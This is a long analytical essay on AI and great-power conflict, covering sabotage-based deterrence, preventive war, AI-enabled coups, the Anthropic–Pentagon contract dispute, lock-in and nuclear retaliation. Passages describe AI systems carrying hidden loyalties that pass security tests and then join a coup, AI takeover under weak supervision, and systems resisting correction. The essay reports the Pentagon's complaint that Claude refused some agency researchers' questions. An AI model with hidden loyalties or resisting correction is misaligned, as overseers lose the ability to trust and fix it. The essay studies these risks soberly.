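In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on these less drastic options. They called it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, if any state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, and no state tries because each expects this response.

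Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as its rival. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. The second is that China would therefore sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by six months or more. The third is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney thinks each claim is more likely than not, but doubts that all three hold. He adds that Russia might have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, because it has little hope of competing in AI by other means.

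Rivals may fear an accident as well as domination. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state racing to superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every other country too. China would then have a reason to stop an American project whether it expected the project to succeed or fail. Even American allies might want the project stopped if they thought it was reckless.

The proposed response would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and could end in wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other government a chance to stop and shows it how seriously its rival takes the matter. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss these steps in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

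Countries ordinarily try to make their most valuable sites hard to attack, but under MAIM, stability depends on each side being able to damage the other's AI projects. Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity, though AI companies are unlikely to welcome this advice.

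Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in favour of the idea, predicts only that MAIM will become the default as nations recognise the danger. Deterrence needs more than the ability to attack, because the other side has to expect the attack and change its plans as a result. If that were already happening, there should be some sign of governments threatening AI projects or slowing them down out of fear. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. Covert sabotage may have escaped notice, but a threat can deter only those who know about it.

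### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence depends on an event everyone can recognise, such as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no equivalent. Companies improve their models gradually, and each improvement looks much like the last. A rival that waits for an unmistakable threat may act too late, but if it attacks earlier, it may start a conflict over an ordinary commercial product.

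Hendrycks has proposed a red line at what he calls an *intelligence recursion*, in which a state sets thousands of AI systems to do AI research without human involvement. The line is sensible because a small lead could start to grow very quickly at that point. MIRI objects that it comes too late. If the recursion moved fast, a rival might have only days or weeks to detect it, decide what to do and act. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because models improve at many things together, so a better programming assistant is usually also a better AI researcher. Developers also often improve a model considerably after its initial training, in ways they did not foresee.

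Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the power grid. Delaney similarly points out that nobody has announced exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would fire.

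These examples show that vague threats can work, but a foreign government gives up little by not attacking the American power grid. An AI company moves closer to the red line whenever it improves its product, and it makes money by doing so. A vague threat is therefore much less likely to stop it.

Any red line also requires good intelligence about what the other side is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe their rivals' progress than MAIM's supporters admit. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage helps solve this problem by giving states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this reasoning circular, because a government needs inspections to know when its threat applies but needs a believable threat to get them. The government could instead threaten targets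 unconnected with dangerous AI, but that would be ordinary blackmail, which a great power would have strong reasons to resist.

Michael Mazarr of RAND fears that uncertainty would make both sides jumpy. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he repeats an earlier warning, made with two colleagues, that each government would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could cause an early or mistaken attack. But they think this risk would arise in any race to superintelligence, and that talks, inspections and a known ladder of responses would reduce it.

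### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

A cyberattack might ruin a training run, but the developer could resume from an earlier saved version. Damage to hardware may also be limited. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing them without stopping them. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

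Hendrycks and Khoja have a reasonable answer to part of this. The most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which give off too much heat to hide easily underground. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links, and many laboratories have poor security. A country could disperse or protect its computers, but this would divert time and money from research. Sabotage seems more likely to delay a rival by several months than to end its project.

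If China were close behind, delaying the leader by a few months could let it catch up. China could also narrow the gap without destroying anything by stealing the leading model, though it might lack the computing power to make full use of it. A delay is worth much less to a country with no serious project of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as such a country and think it might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

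Even successful sabotage may not deter a state from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues that a state that gives up its project to avoid an attack loses about as much as one that carries on and is attacked, so it might as well try. Suppose sabotage stopped four out of five attempts. A government that gained nothing by holding back would still prefer a one-in-five chance of success, unless a failed attempt left it worse off than not trying.

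The state would also have wasted money on the project and could expect worse attacks if it continued. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. If states aimed their threats at the riskiest methods, developers might choose safer ones. A rival that ignored every warning and fortified its data centres would at least make its intentions clear. But that is a more modest benefit than deterring every state from trying to build superintelligence, and the other states would still have to decide whether to go to war.

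MIRI distinguishes *deterrence by denial*, which convinces a rival that an attempt will fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which makes even a successful attempt too costly. MAIM begins as denial, but if limited sabotage only causes delays, the threat has to expand to targets unrelated to AI. MIRI thinks this would be much more dangerous, because each side's threats would start to resemble preparations for a general war.

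### The risk of escalation

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would carry out even a fairly limited attack on American data centres. They note that the 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike would be more provocative still. China's leaders might prefer the risk of being dominated in a few years to the risk of nuclear war soon. The United States could also publicly commit to severe retaliation, which might protect its AI project from sabotage and let the race continue.

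Another obstacle is that governments currently regard training an AI model as legal and normal, and a missile attack on a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect attitudes to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do. The taboo against attacking data centres has already weakened. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it did so during a conflict with the United States. Opening a war with such an attack would be a much bigger step.

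Secret sabotage might not avoid this danger, because a victim that could not identify its attacker might blame the wrong country or treat an ordinary breakdown as the first move in a war. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, observes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a government would also have trouble threatening retaliation for an attack it could not trace. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this problem unimportant for MAIM, since the fear of sabotage can discourage a race even when nobody knows who is responsible.

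Hendrycks and Khoja answer many of these criticisms by arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that MAIM only tries to make the race more orderly. They are right that China would still have reason to fear an American lead without MAIM. But it does not follow that a doctrine of sabotage would reduce the danger. Cold War deterrence worked because each side could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither had much to gain by striking. Mazarr objects that MAIM does the opposite by making both sides permanently ready to strike first. It also gives each side a reason to win the race before the other can act, because a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough might be able to block the other's attack.

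If the critics are right that sabotage cannot stop an American project, China has fewer options short of war. It might submit, as Aschenbrenner expects, because war would be so destructive. But if its leaders thought submission meant the end of their rule, they might go straight to a larger attack. Mazarr would prefer to combine mutual restraint with AI systems that can survive sabotage, but this would help only if each side could believe the other would show restraint.

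### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) treated preventive war as a political question in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assumed that rapid progress towards AGI would continue, identified the variables that affect the pressure for preventive war, and applied them to three scenarios. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

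This is less surprising given how much a government would have to believe before it attacked. It would have to expect a large loss of power soon and see no better alternative to war. It would also need some confidence that an attack would prevent the loss and that the war would stay within bearable limits. China might hope to catch up a few months later or steal the leading model, and either would be much safer than attacking a nuclear power.

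Doubt about any one of these beliefs can make waiting worthwhile. In the earlier example, where the rising state's chance of winning is 0.5, fighting is worth 3 to the declining state if war would cost it 2. Suppose the declining state does not know whether its rival's AI will raise the rival's chance of winning to 0.95 next period or leave it at 0.5 permanently. If it waits and nothing changes, it can still get 3 next period. It therefore attacks only if it puts the probability of the large shift above about 26 per cent. If war would cost it 3, that threshold rises to about 44 per cent.

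Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from getting one. One possible reason comes from the shifting-power model. Suppose only one state has AGI and it would win a war today with probability 0.9, but its rival is about to catch up and make the odds even. If the leader fights now, it gets 9 minus its war costs. If it waits, it gets at most 1 this period, and after that only what it can secure at even odds. It does better to fight if war would cost it less than 8. That limit is twice the one for the declining state in the original example, because the leader has much more to lose. The leader may also expect lower war costs, since it already has the better technology.

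Peace might not follow once the United States has pulled ahead. It would have an AGI monopoly to protect, and China would have strong reason to work on an AGI of its own. Unless the US lead were large enough to stop China from catching up, or the two countries reached a settlement, Washington could be tempted to start a preventive war, a temptation people usually attribute to Beijing.

The low estimate of the risk depends on what leaders believe, which can change quickly. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, summarises the RAND finding by saying that AI does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that experts who tell governments how much AI could change the balance of power may give leaders a motive to attack, but that keeping quiet would leave leaders unprepared for the change. Keeping quiet seems worse, since governments have their own analysts and may hear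 the most alarming version from someone else.

Policy exercises hint at how such beliefs would affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises about how the United States should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise do not bear the consequences of their choices, so this is weak evidence about what a president would do. Still, participants' views of the technology made a large difference even though they were reacting to the same facts.

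Mueller, like Rendall and colleagues, warns that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could be enough to provoke an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing for advanced AI whatever course its arrival takes. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against AI-enabled forces, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking.

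Some evidence suggests that leaders do not yet see AI as a reason for preventive war. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea of a brief window for a preventive strike as an example of the hype around military AI. If most officials share that view, the immediate risk is low. But an unexpected advance could change some officials' minds, and they would be the most likely to start a war.

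### Less time to find a deal

Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the usual reasons for expecting restraint are weaker with AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas about deterrence, set up lines of communication and learn how the other side behaved. Leading AI companies can overtake each other within weeks or months. If military power began to shift that fast, a government might believe it would soon lose the ability to act, and might strike on incomplete information. Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, though it fits the usual definition of preventive war.

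He also describes a *flash war*, in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that fighting spreads before anyone understands what has happened. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. Officials could use a hotline to correct a misunderstanding in an ordinary crisis, but it might be too slow in a flash war. Caution and slow procurement may delay armed forces' use of AI, but Brundage expects competition to make such delays increasingly hard to tolerate.

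A flash war can start without a commitment problem, because no government has to decide that fighting is better than waiting. The two dangers could still reinforce each other. If a country feared a sudden disarming attack, it might give its automated systems more freedom to respond, and its rival might see that as preparation for an attack.

Even when there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to war, they may not find it in time. In the bargaining model, governments know what is at stake and can compare the terms on offer. But during very rapid AI progress, officials might rely on an assessment of the balance of power that was six months out of date. One government might reject a reasonable offer because it thought it deserved more, and only later discover how weak its position had become. The best agreement might also be complicated and without diplomatic precedent, perhaps with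 joint control of computing power and an AI system to check compliance. Leaders could learn to trust such an arrangement over ten years, but they might have only a few weeks.

Stress would make mistakes more likely, and leaders might not want the same things as their citizens. A dictator who expected AI to replace the soldiers and officials he depended on might worry less about whether a war was unpopular. National pride could also lead leaders to reject terms that would leave ordinary people much better off, especially if those terms meant giving up some sovereignty. In these cases, the leader would refuse a peaceful bargain that the country would be better off accepting.

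Better information would help with some of these failures, and so would early talks about how to share the benefits of AI and the power it brings. Offering only material benefits would not be enough, because many governments value having a say in world affairs for its own sake.

Slower progress would give leaders more time. In the shifting-power model, it could also replace one loss of power too large for the rising state to compensate for with several smaller ones that it could. A temporary pause is riskier. It might prevent a war if governments used it to agree on the facts and negotiate. But if some continued working in secret, or if progress resumed much faster afterwards, power could shift more suddenly than it would have without the pause.

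## The case that the result would be domination

A lead big enough to make resistance pointless also removes whatever used to restrain the country that holds it. Critics can therefore object to the outcome even if the dangerous period passes without a war, China accepts that it cannot win and signs whatever terms the United States offers, and great powers never fight each other again.

"Domination" can mean several things. The United States might dominate other countries while its own elections carried on as before. A president, or the head of an AI company, might use the same technology to rule Americans. AI systems might end up in control, with no human able to overrule them. Protecting against one outcome can make another more likely. For example, a single secret government project might keep American AI out of Chinese hands, but it would put the technology under the control of a few officials.

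### Power over other countries

Trampling, the use of a lead against another country's survival, need not involve killing anyone. The holder of the lead could disarm a rival, replace its government or write its laws. Many people would be glad to see some of the world's governments fall, and Amodei's hope of weakening autocracies from within appeals to that feeling. But if the holder misjudged what the population wanted, or went on to trample countries that nobody wanted to liberate, no one could stop it.

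Some philosophers would object even if the holder never used its advantage. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a kind master still dominates his slave, because he could turn cruel whenever he liked. By that standard, the United States would dominate China from the day its lead became decisive, even if it never gave China an order. Weak countries already live beside much stronger ones, but today they can usually find other trading partners and allies, and the strong countries compete for their friendship.

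Promises are a poor substitute for that kind of protection. Governments keep treaties partly because they would lose too much by breaking them. Suppose a state would gain 30 units of benefit at once by breaking a treaty but lose 5 a year in trade and cooperation, starting next year. If it values each year at 0.9 of the year before, its future losses add up to 45, so it keeps the treaty. If the other countries become so weak that they can withhold only 1 a year, the losses add up to 9, and the state gains more than it loses by breaking the treaty.

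Patell and Guest expect concern for reputation to weaken in much the same way. Other governments normally punish a broken promise the next time they deal with the state that broke it, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might hardly need to deal with them. Its own voters might not mind if their leader broke a promise to an adversary and the country gained from it.

A record of good behaviour is also weak evidence about what a state would do with far more power. The United States has pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China, but it made those pledges when other countries could resist it. Patell and Guest add that a country's aims can change, because new people take office and power changes the people who have it. Even if each new administration had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise, the chance that five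 in a row would keep it would be 59 per cent, and for ten it would be 35 per cent.

A state might come to dominate the others without breaking any promise. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores whether a country could reach a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Such a country would not have attacked anyone or broken any international norm, so a treaty against aggression would not prevent its rise.

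### Power at home

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs many other people to go along. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. People who talk about an American or a Chinese lead tend to overlook this, because they treat each country as if it were one person.

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. In the simplest version, a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Each replacement could look like ordinary modernisation, since the systems might be cheaper and better at the job. But soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and a system trained only to obey its commander would carry them out. The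 leader could ignore a lost election and still use the systems to collect taxes and guard parliament.

A plot could also begin inside an AI company. Its leaders might train systems that appear to serve customers but are secretly loyal to the leaders themselves. Military robots with this hidden loyalty might pass every security test and then join a coup after the army had deployed them. The danger grows once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, because a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to its successors. A single act of tampering might then affect every ministry that bought the company's products, and very few people would be close enough to the work to notice.

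Davidson and his co-authors also worry that a small group in a company or a government project might have exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design. The computers used to train a leading model can run a great many copies of it, so the group would in effect have a huge expert staff that no court or opposition party could match. It might then gain power gradually through legal or half-legal means, without needing to attack the capital.

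All this assumes AI good enough to replace nearly everyone a ruler depends on. Until then, plotters would need generals and technicians, who might refuse or reveal the plot. The opponents of a coup would have AI too, unless someone had kept it from them. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to build systems that refuse to help with coups and to let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the best systems, and governments to buy critical AI from more than one supplier. These are sensible precautions, but a government in a close race might see each of them as a delay or a security risk.

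### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of who controls powerful AI within a country has already reached the courts. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

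In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, gives the sequence of events. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, officials had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries.

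The Pentagon held that once it had acquired a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate its operations. The democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Commanders also have good reason to worry about software that might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Anthropic considered the two prohibited uses unsafe and would not remove the limits.

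Two courts reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, could point to no credible threat, and had misunderstood how the technology worked when it assessed the risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in that case did not require a bad motive. The Pentagon cited Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The majority thought these two incidents were enough to justify the Pentagon's concern about relying on Claude.

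Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing by the full court, but Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

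The appeal ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. It doesn't force Anthropic to drop its restrictions or bar the company from the rest of the federal government. An aspiring autocrat would badly want the two uses in dispute, since one replaces soldiers who might refuse an order and the other helps find opponents. A company that forbids them is a check on the government, but not a strong one if the government can buy from a rival.

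The company's power is a concern too. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised, and that the court's majority found this fear reasonable. Judge Lin found no basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model. But a hidden loyalty would depend on the same ability of a developer to decide how a system behaves after a customer has come to rely on it. Legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons would be a better safeguard than a contract, because it could bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers.

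Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations sees the quarrel as a sign that the United States has not decided whether firms or the state should govern AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. In China, he says, the Communist Party is clearly in command, and he counts its stable relationship with companies as a competitive advantage. The party's control also means that Chinese companies would find it harder to refuse if their rulers wanted to use AI against the public.

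The dispute would not necessarily reassure Beijing either. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A foreign government may give little weight to an American firm's refusal to build a weapon if it expects the firm to obey Washington eventually.

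### How a national lead and a coup could feed each other

A race with a foreign rival gives leaders reasons to concentrate control of AI in fewer hands. They may want to merge competing companies into one national project, keep its progress secret from most of the legislature and suspend slow procurement rules. Each step could be a reasonable response to espionage or the fear of falling behind, but together they would make it possible for a small group to have exclusive access to the AI. If the project then produced a decisive lead, sanctions and diplomatic isolation would lose most of their force, and foreign governments could do little to help the domestic opposition.

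A coup could also turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Forethought thinks that a country trying to outgrow all the others would have to stop its technology from spreading, which would be very hard in a free economy. Suppose an American company has superintelligent AI and a German manufacturer has factories. The American company could make a lot of money by teaching the Germans to build advanced robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. The US government could ban this sale and thousands like it, but companies would lobby against the bans and look for ways around them.

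An elected government that blocked sales to keep foreigners from catching up would have trouble explaining to voters why it was making them poorer for the sake of a larger share of world output. A small group that had seized power would face less resistance, because it could use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. Foreign governments therefore have a stake in the health of American institutions, since a promise from an accountable president may be worth very little if a successor can rule without Congress.

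The two don't always help each other. A coup might drive away engineers and frighten allies into withholding essential equipment, such as the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips. It could also persuade a rival that war was now the safer choice. These effects would hurt plotters most if they acted early, while they still needed skilled people and foreign suppliers, and much less if they waited until AI could replace both.

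### Whether any human would be in control

All of this depends on someone being able to make the AI systems obey. If nobody can, a national lead or a successful coup might put the AI systems in charge. Patell and Guest note that engineers still cannot reliably make AI systems refuse requests that developers want refused. Controlling much more capable systems may be harder.

A coup would probably make this danger worse. The plotters would have to give AI systems control of weapons and government offices, often in a hurry. They could not ask many ordinary people to supervise the systems, because those people might object to the coup. If the systems had aims of their own, they would have great power and little supervision. Measures that prevent a small group from seizing power may therefore also help prevent an AI takeover.

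But better control of AI could increase the danger from people. A machine that does exactly what it is told is much more useful to a dictator than an unreliable one. Developers could train it to refuse orders to help with a coup, but then it would have to be able to disobey the people in charge of it. Many safety researchers want humans to be able to correct a system or shut it down if its training has gone wrong. A system that resisted every change to its rules might stop a tyrant as well as an engineer trying to fix a serious mistake.

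### Rule without an end

People have escaped from bad governments partly because those governments didn't last. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, George Orwell listed four ways a ruling group can fall. Outsiders conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group emerges, or the rulers lose their will to govern. Advanced AI could weaken all four. A state with a decisive strategic advantage has no one to fear abroad. AI could run its economy, detect a revolt early and replace the officials and officers who might have formed a discontented middle group, and AI enforcers would not lose the will to maintain its rule.

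In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan examined whether totalitarianism could last, without assuming anything like superintelligence. He emphasised succession as a weakness of totalitarian regimes, since the Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died and China changed course after Mao. He also thought that such regimes were in danger as long as people could compare them with freer and richer countries. A world government would remove that comparison, and technology might solve the problem of succession. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more, though he admitted that this was guesswork.

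AI could solve the succession problem more completely than a longer human life would. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI would make extreme *lock-in* technically feasible, meaning that an arrangement of power or values could become extremely hard to change. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors read the founding documents differently. An AI system can store its goals digitally, compare copies kept in many places, and restore an earlier version if one copy begins to change.

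Suppose each copy had a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, independently of the others. With three copies, two or more would fail in the same year about once in 3,400 years. With seven, a majority would fail in the same year about once in three million years. If the system repaired the damaged copies each year, it could preserve its original goals for a very long time. The copies and repairs would not protect it against a fault that all the copies shared, and they would also preserve any mistakes in the original goals.

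Finnveden and his co-authors thought that an institution run by AI systems could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Engineers would have to build AI that reliably pursued the goals it was given, and the institution would need enough power to defeat any challenger. Either a decisive strategic advantage or a voluntary agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers would supply that power, so a negotiated peace could be as permanent as a conquest.

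A negotiated peace would preserve the aims of whoever signed it, so it matters whom the negotiating AI systems serve. If they were loyal to their countries' leaders rather than to the countries, the leaders could agree to protect each other against their own citizens. The United States and China would then be at peace, but neither population could change its government. Outsiders would find this hard to prevent, because the agreement might be secret and both governments would benefit.

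Lock-in could also preserve good things, such as a ban on slavery or a right to leave the country. But a generation that made all its convictions permanent would have to be sure it had no serious moral errors left to discover, and every past generation would have been wrong to think so. Locking in only a ban on conquest would avoid this problem, provided the enforcer kept to that role.

### Why the holder might hold back

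Trade might not prevent domination, even if a dominant country could find it more attractive than conquest. Chip production alone depends on suppliers in many countries, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. But if an economy could double every year, or eventually every few weeks, its rulers might accept a short loss in return for permanent dominance. They could also demand better terms by threatening to stop trading. Trade doesn't guarantee freedom either, since empires traded with their colonies.

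Democratic publics might refuse to take part. Americans who value liberty and prosperity would have reasons to oppose a policy that excluded other democracies and made everyone poorer, including themselves. Patell and Guest think a government would lose something valuable if it ruled as a tyrant when it could have led by example, but they doubt that this loss would be enough to make its promises believable. Public opinion is probably the best of these restraints while elections still matter, but a successful coup would remove it first.

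Members of a dominant coalition might also worry about setting a precedent for leaving some of them behind later. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, in a world where the larger of two trading blocs always outgrows the smaller. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. This could continue until only two people were left, neither able to outgrow the other. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc. But a shared ideology might hold that bloc together, and a single country's government could forbid any part of the country from breaking away, though neither would protect people outside the bloc.

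Abundance might not make domination less tempting, even though it would let the holder of the advantage provide for everyone else with a small share of its wealth. If AI made the world a hundred times richer, the holder could give everyone else 1 per cent of the total, and together they would have as much as the whole world has today. But if each doubling of a ruler's wealth is worth the same to him, a ruler who controls half the world's resources will be as tempted to seize the other half in a rich world as in a poor one. Abundance reduces that temptation only if each doubling matters less to him as he gets richer. It does little to restrain rulers who want status or obedience, or who fear that a rival left alone will eventually catch up.

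These replies all depend partly on the holder's preferences. A settlement among several powers would protect the weaker ones more reliably, because each would have its own interests to defend, and a proposal to persecute one group or fix one ideology permanently would have to get past governments that disagreed with it. Segal writes that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope to build enough AI capacity of their own to depend less on Washington and Beijing, though he doubts that they could keep up if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Several rulers could still collude against their citizens, and a joint enforcer could come to dominate all the parties if it escaped their control. The parties could lower that risk by keeping some independent defences, as Drexler proposes, but then none of them could be certain that the peace would last.

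## Whether any AI lead could overcome nuclear retaliation

The hopes and fears about a decisive AI lead both depend on its holder being able to make rivals obey. A nuclear-armed rival might still refuse, however far behind it was, if it had a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. If China could still destroy American cities after the worst attack the United States could launch, the United States would lose more from a war than it could hope to gain, even if its drones won every battle.

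James Fearon defends this view in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" for everything from existing language models to superintelligence, and thinks none of it is likely to free a state from the danger to its cities. In his bargaining model, AI could bring *p*, the leader's chance of winning a war, close to 1 without reducing *a*, the leader's losses from fighting it. Suppose A has a 99 per cent chance of winning a stake worth 100, but would suffer losses of 80 from B's retaliation. War is then worth only 19 to A, and B can hold out for as much as 81, compared with 1 in the earlier example, where A lost nothing by fighting.

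If Fearon is right, China would not need to accept the terms Aschenbrenner has in mind, and it would have much less reason to start a preventive war. Fearon is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, or spread so much distrust that societies can no longer act together.

### An auction in risk

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict its worst harm on the enemy's population. Fearon, following Thomas Schelling, thinks nuclear weapons changed international politics mainly by removing this requirement. A nuclear-armed country losing on the battlefield can still destroy the winner's cities.

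Fearon compares the older kind of conflict to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. He compares a confrontation between two states with secure nuclear forces to an auction, in which each decides how much risk of nuclear war it will accept. Suppose nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 to each side, and the disputed territory is worth 20 to the stronger state and 100 to the weaker one. The stronger state should give way once the risk of nuclear war passes about 2 per cent, while the weaker one can hold on until about 9 per cent. Doubling the stronger state's army would not change either figure.

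A government in this position can deter a rival by continuing to take steps that might end in disaster, without convincing anyone that it would choose suicide. Sam Winter-Levy gave 80,000 Hours the example of Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's. The United States still has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russians care about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of escalation or of a nuclear accident.

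North Korea is Fearon's main example. It has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with either. A country like that would once have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now the United States cannot safely invade it, and Kim Jong Un has kept developing his weapons despite a huge American advantage in warheads, soldiers and money. Kim probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he would accept greater risks than they would. But North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles, as Fearon acknowledges, so the example isn't a pure test of nuclear deterrence.

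The auction protects what a country cares about most, but a lead in AI could still win much else. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers must expose themselves to cross open ground. A state that could get its way on everything except its rivals' survival would lack a decisive strategic advantage but still be very powerful.

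### Why a first strike would have to be almost perfect

A state could escape retaliation by destroying its rival's weapons before they were launched, stopping nearly all of them afterwards, or doing some of both. If it destroyed 95 per cent of the rival's 400 warheads, 20 would remain, and its missile defences would have to stop every one to save all its cities.

| Warheads that survive, out of 400 | Chance that none gets through if defences stop 90% | Chance that none gets through if defences stop 99% |
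|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
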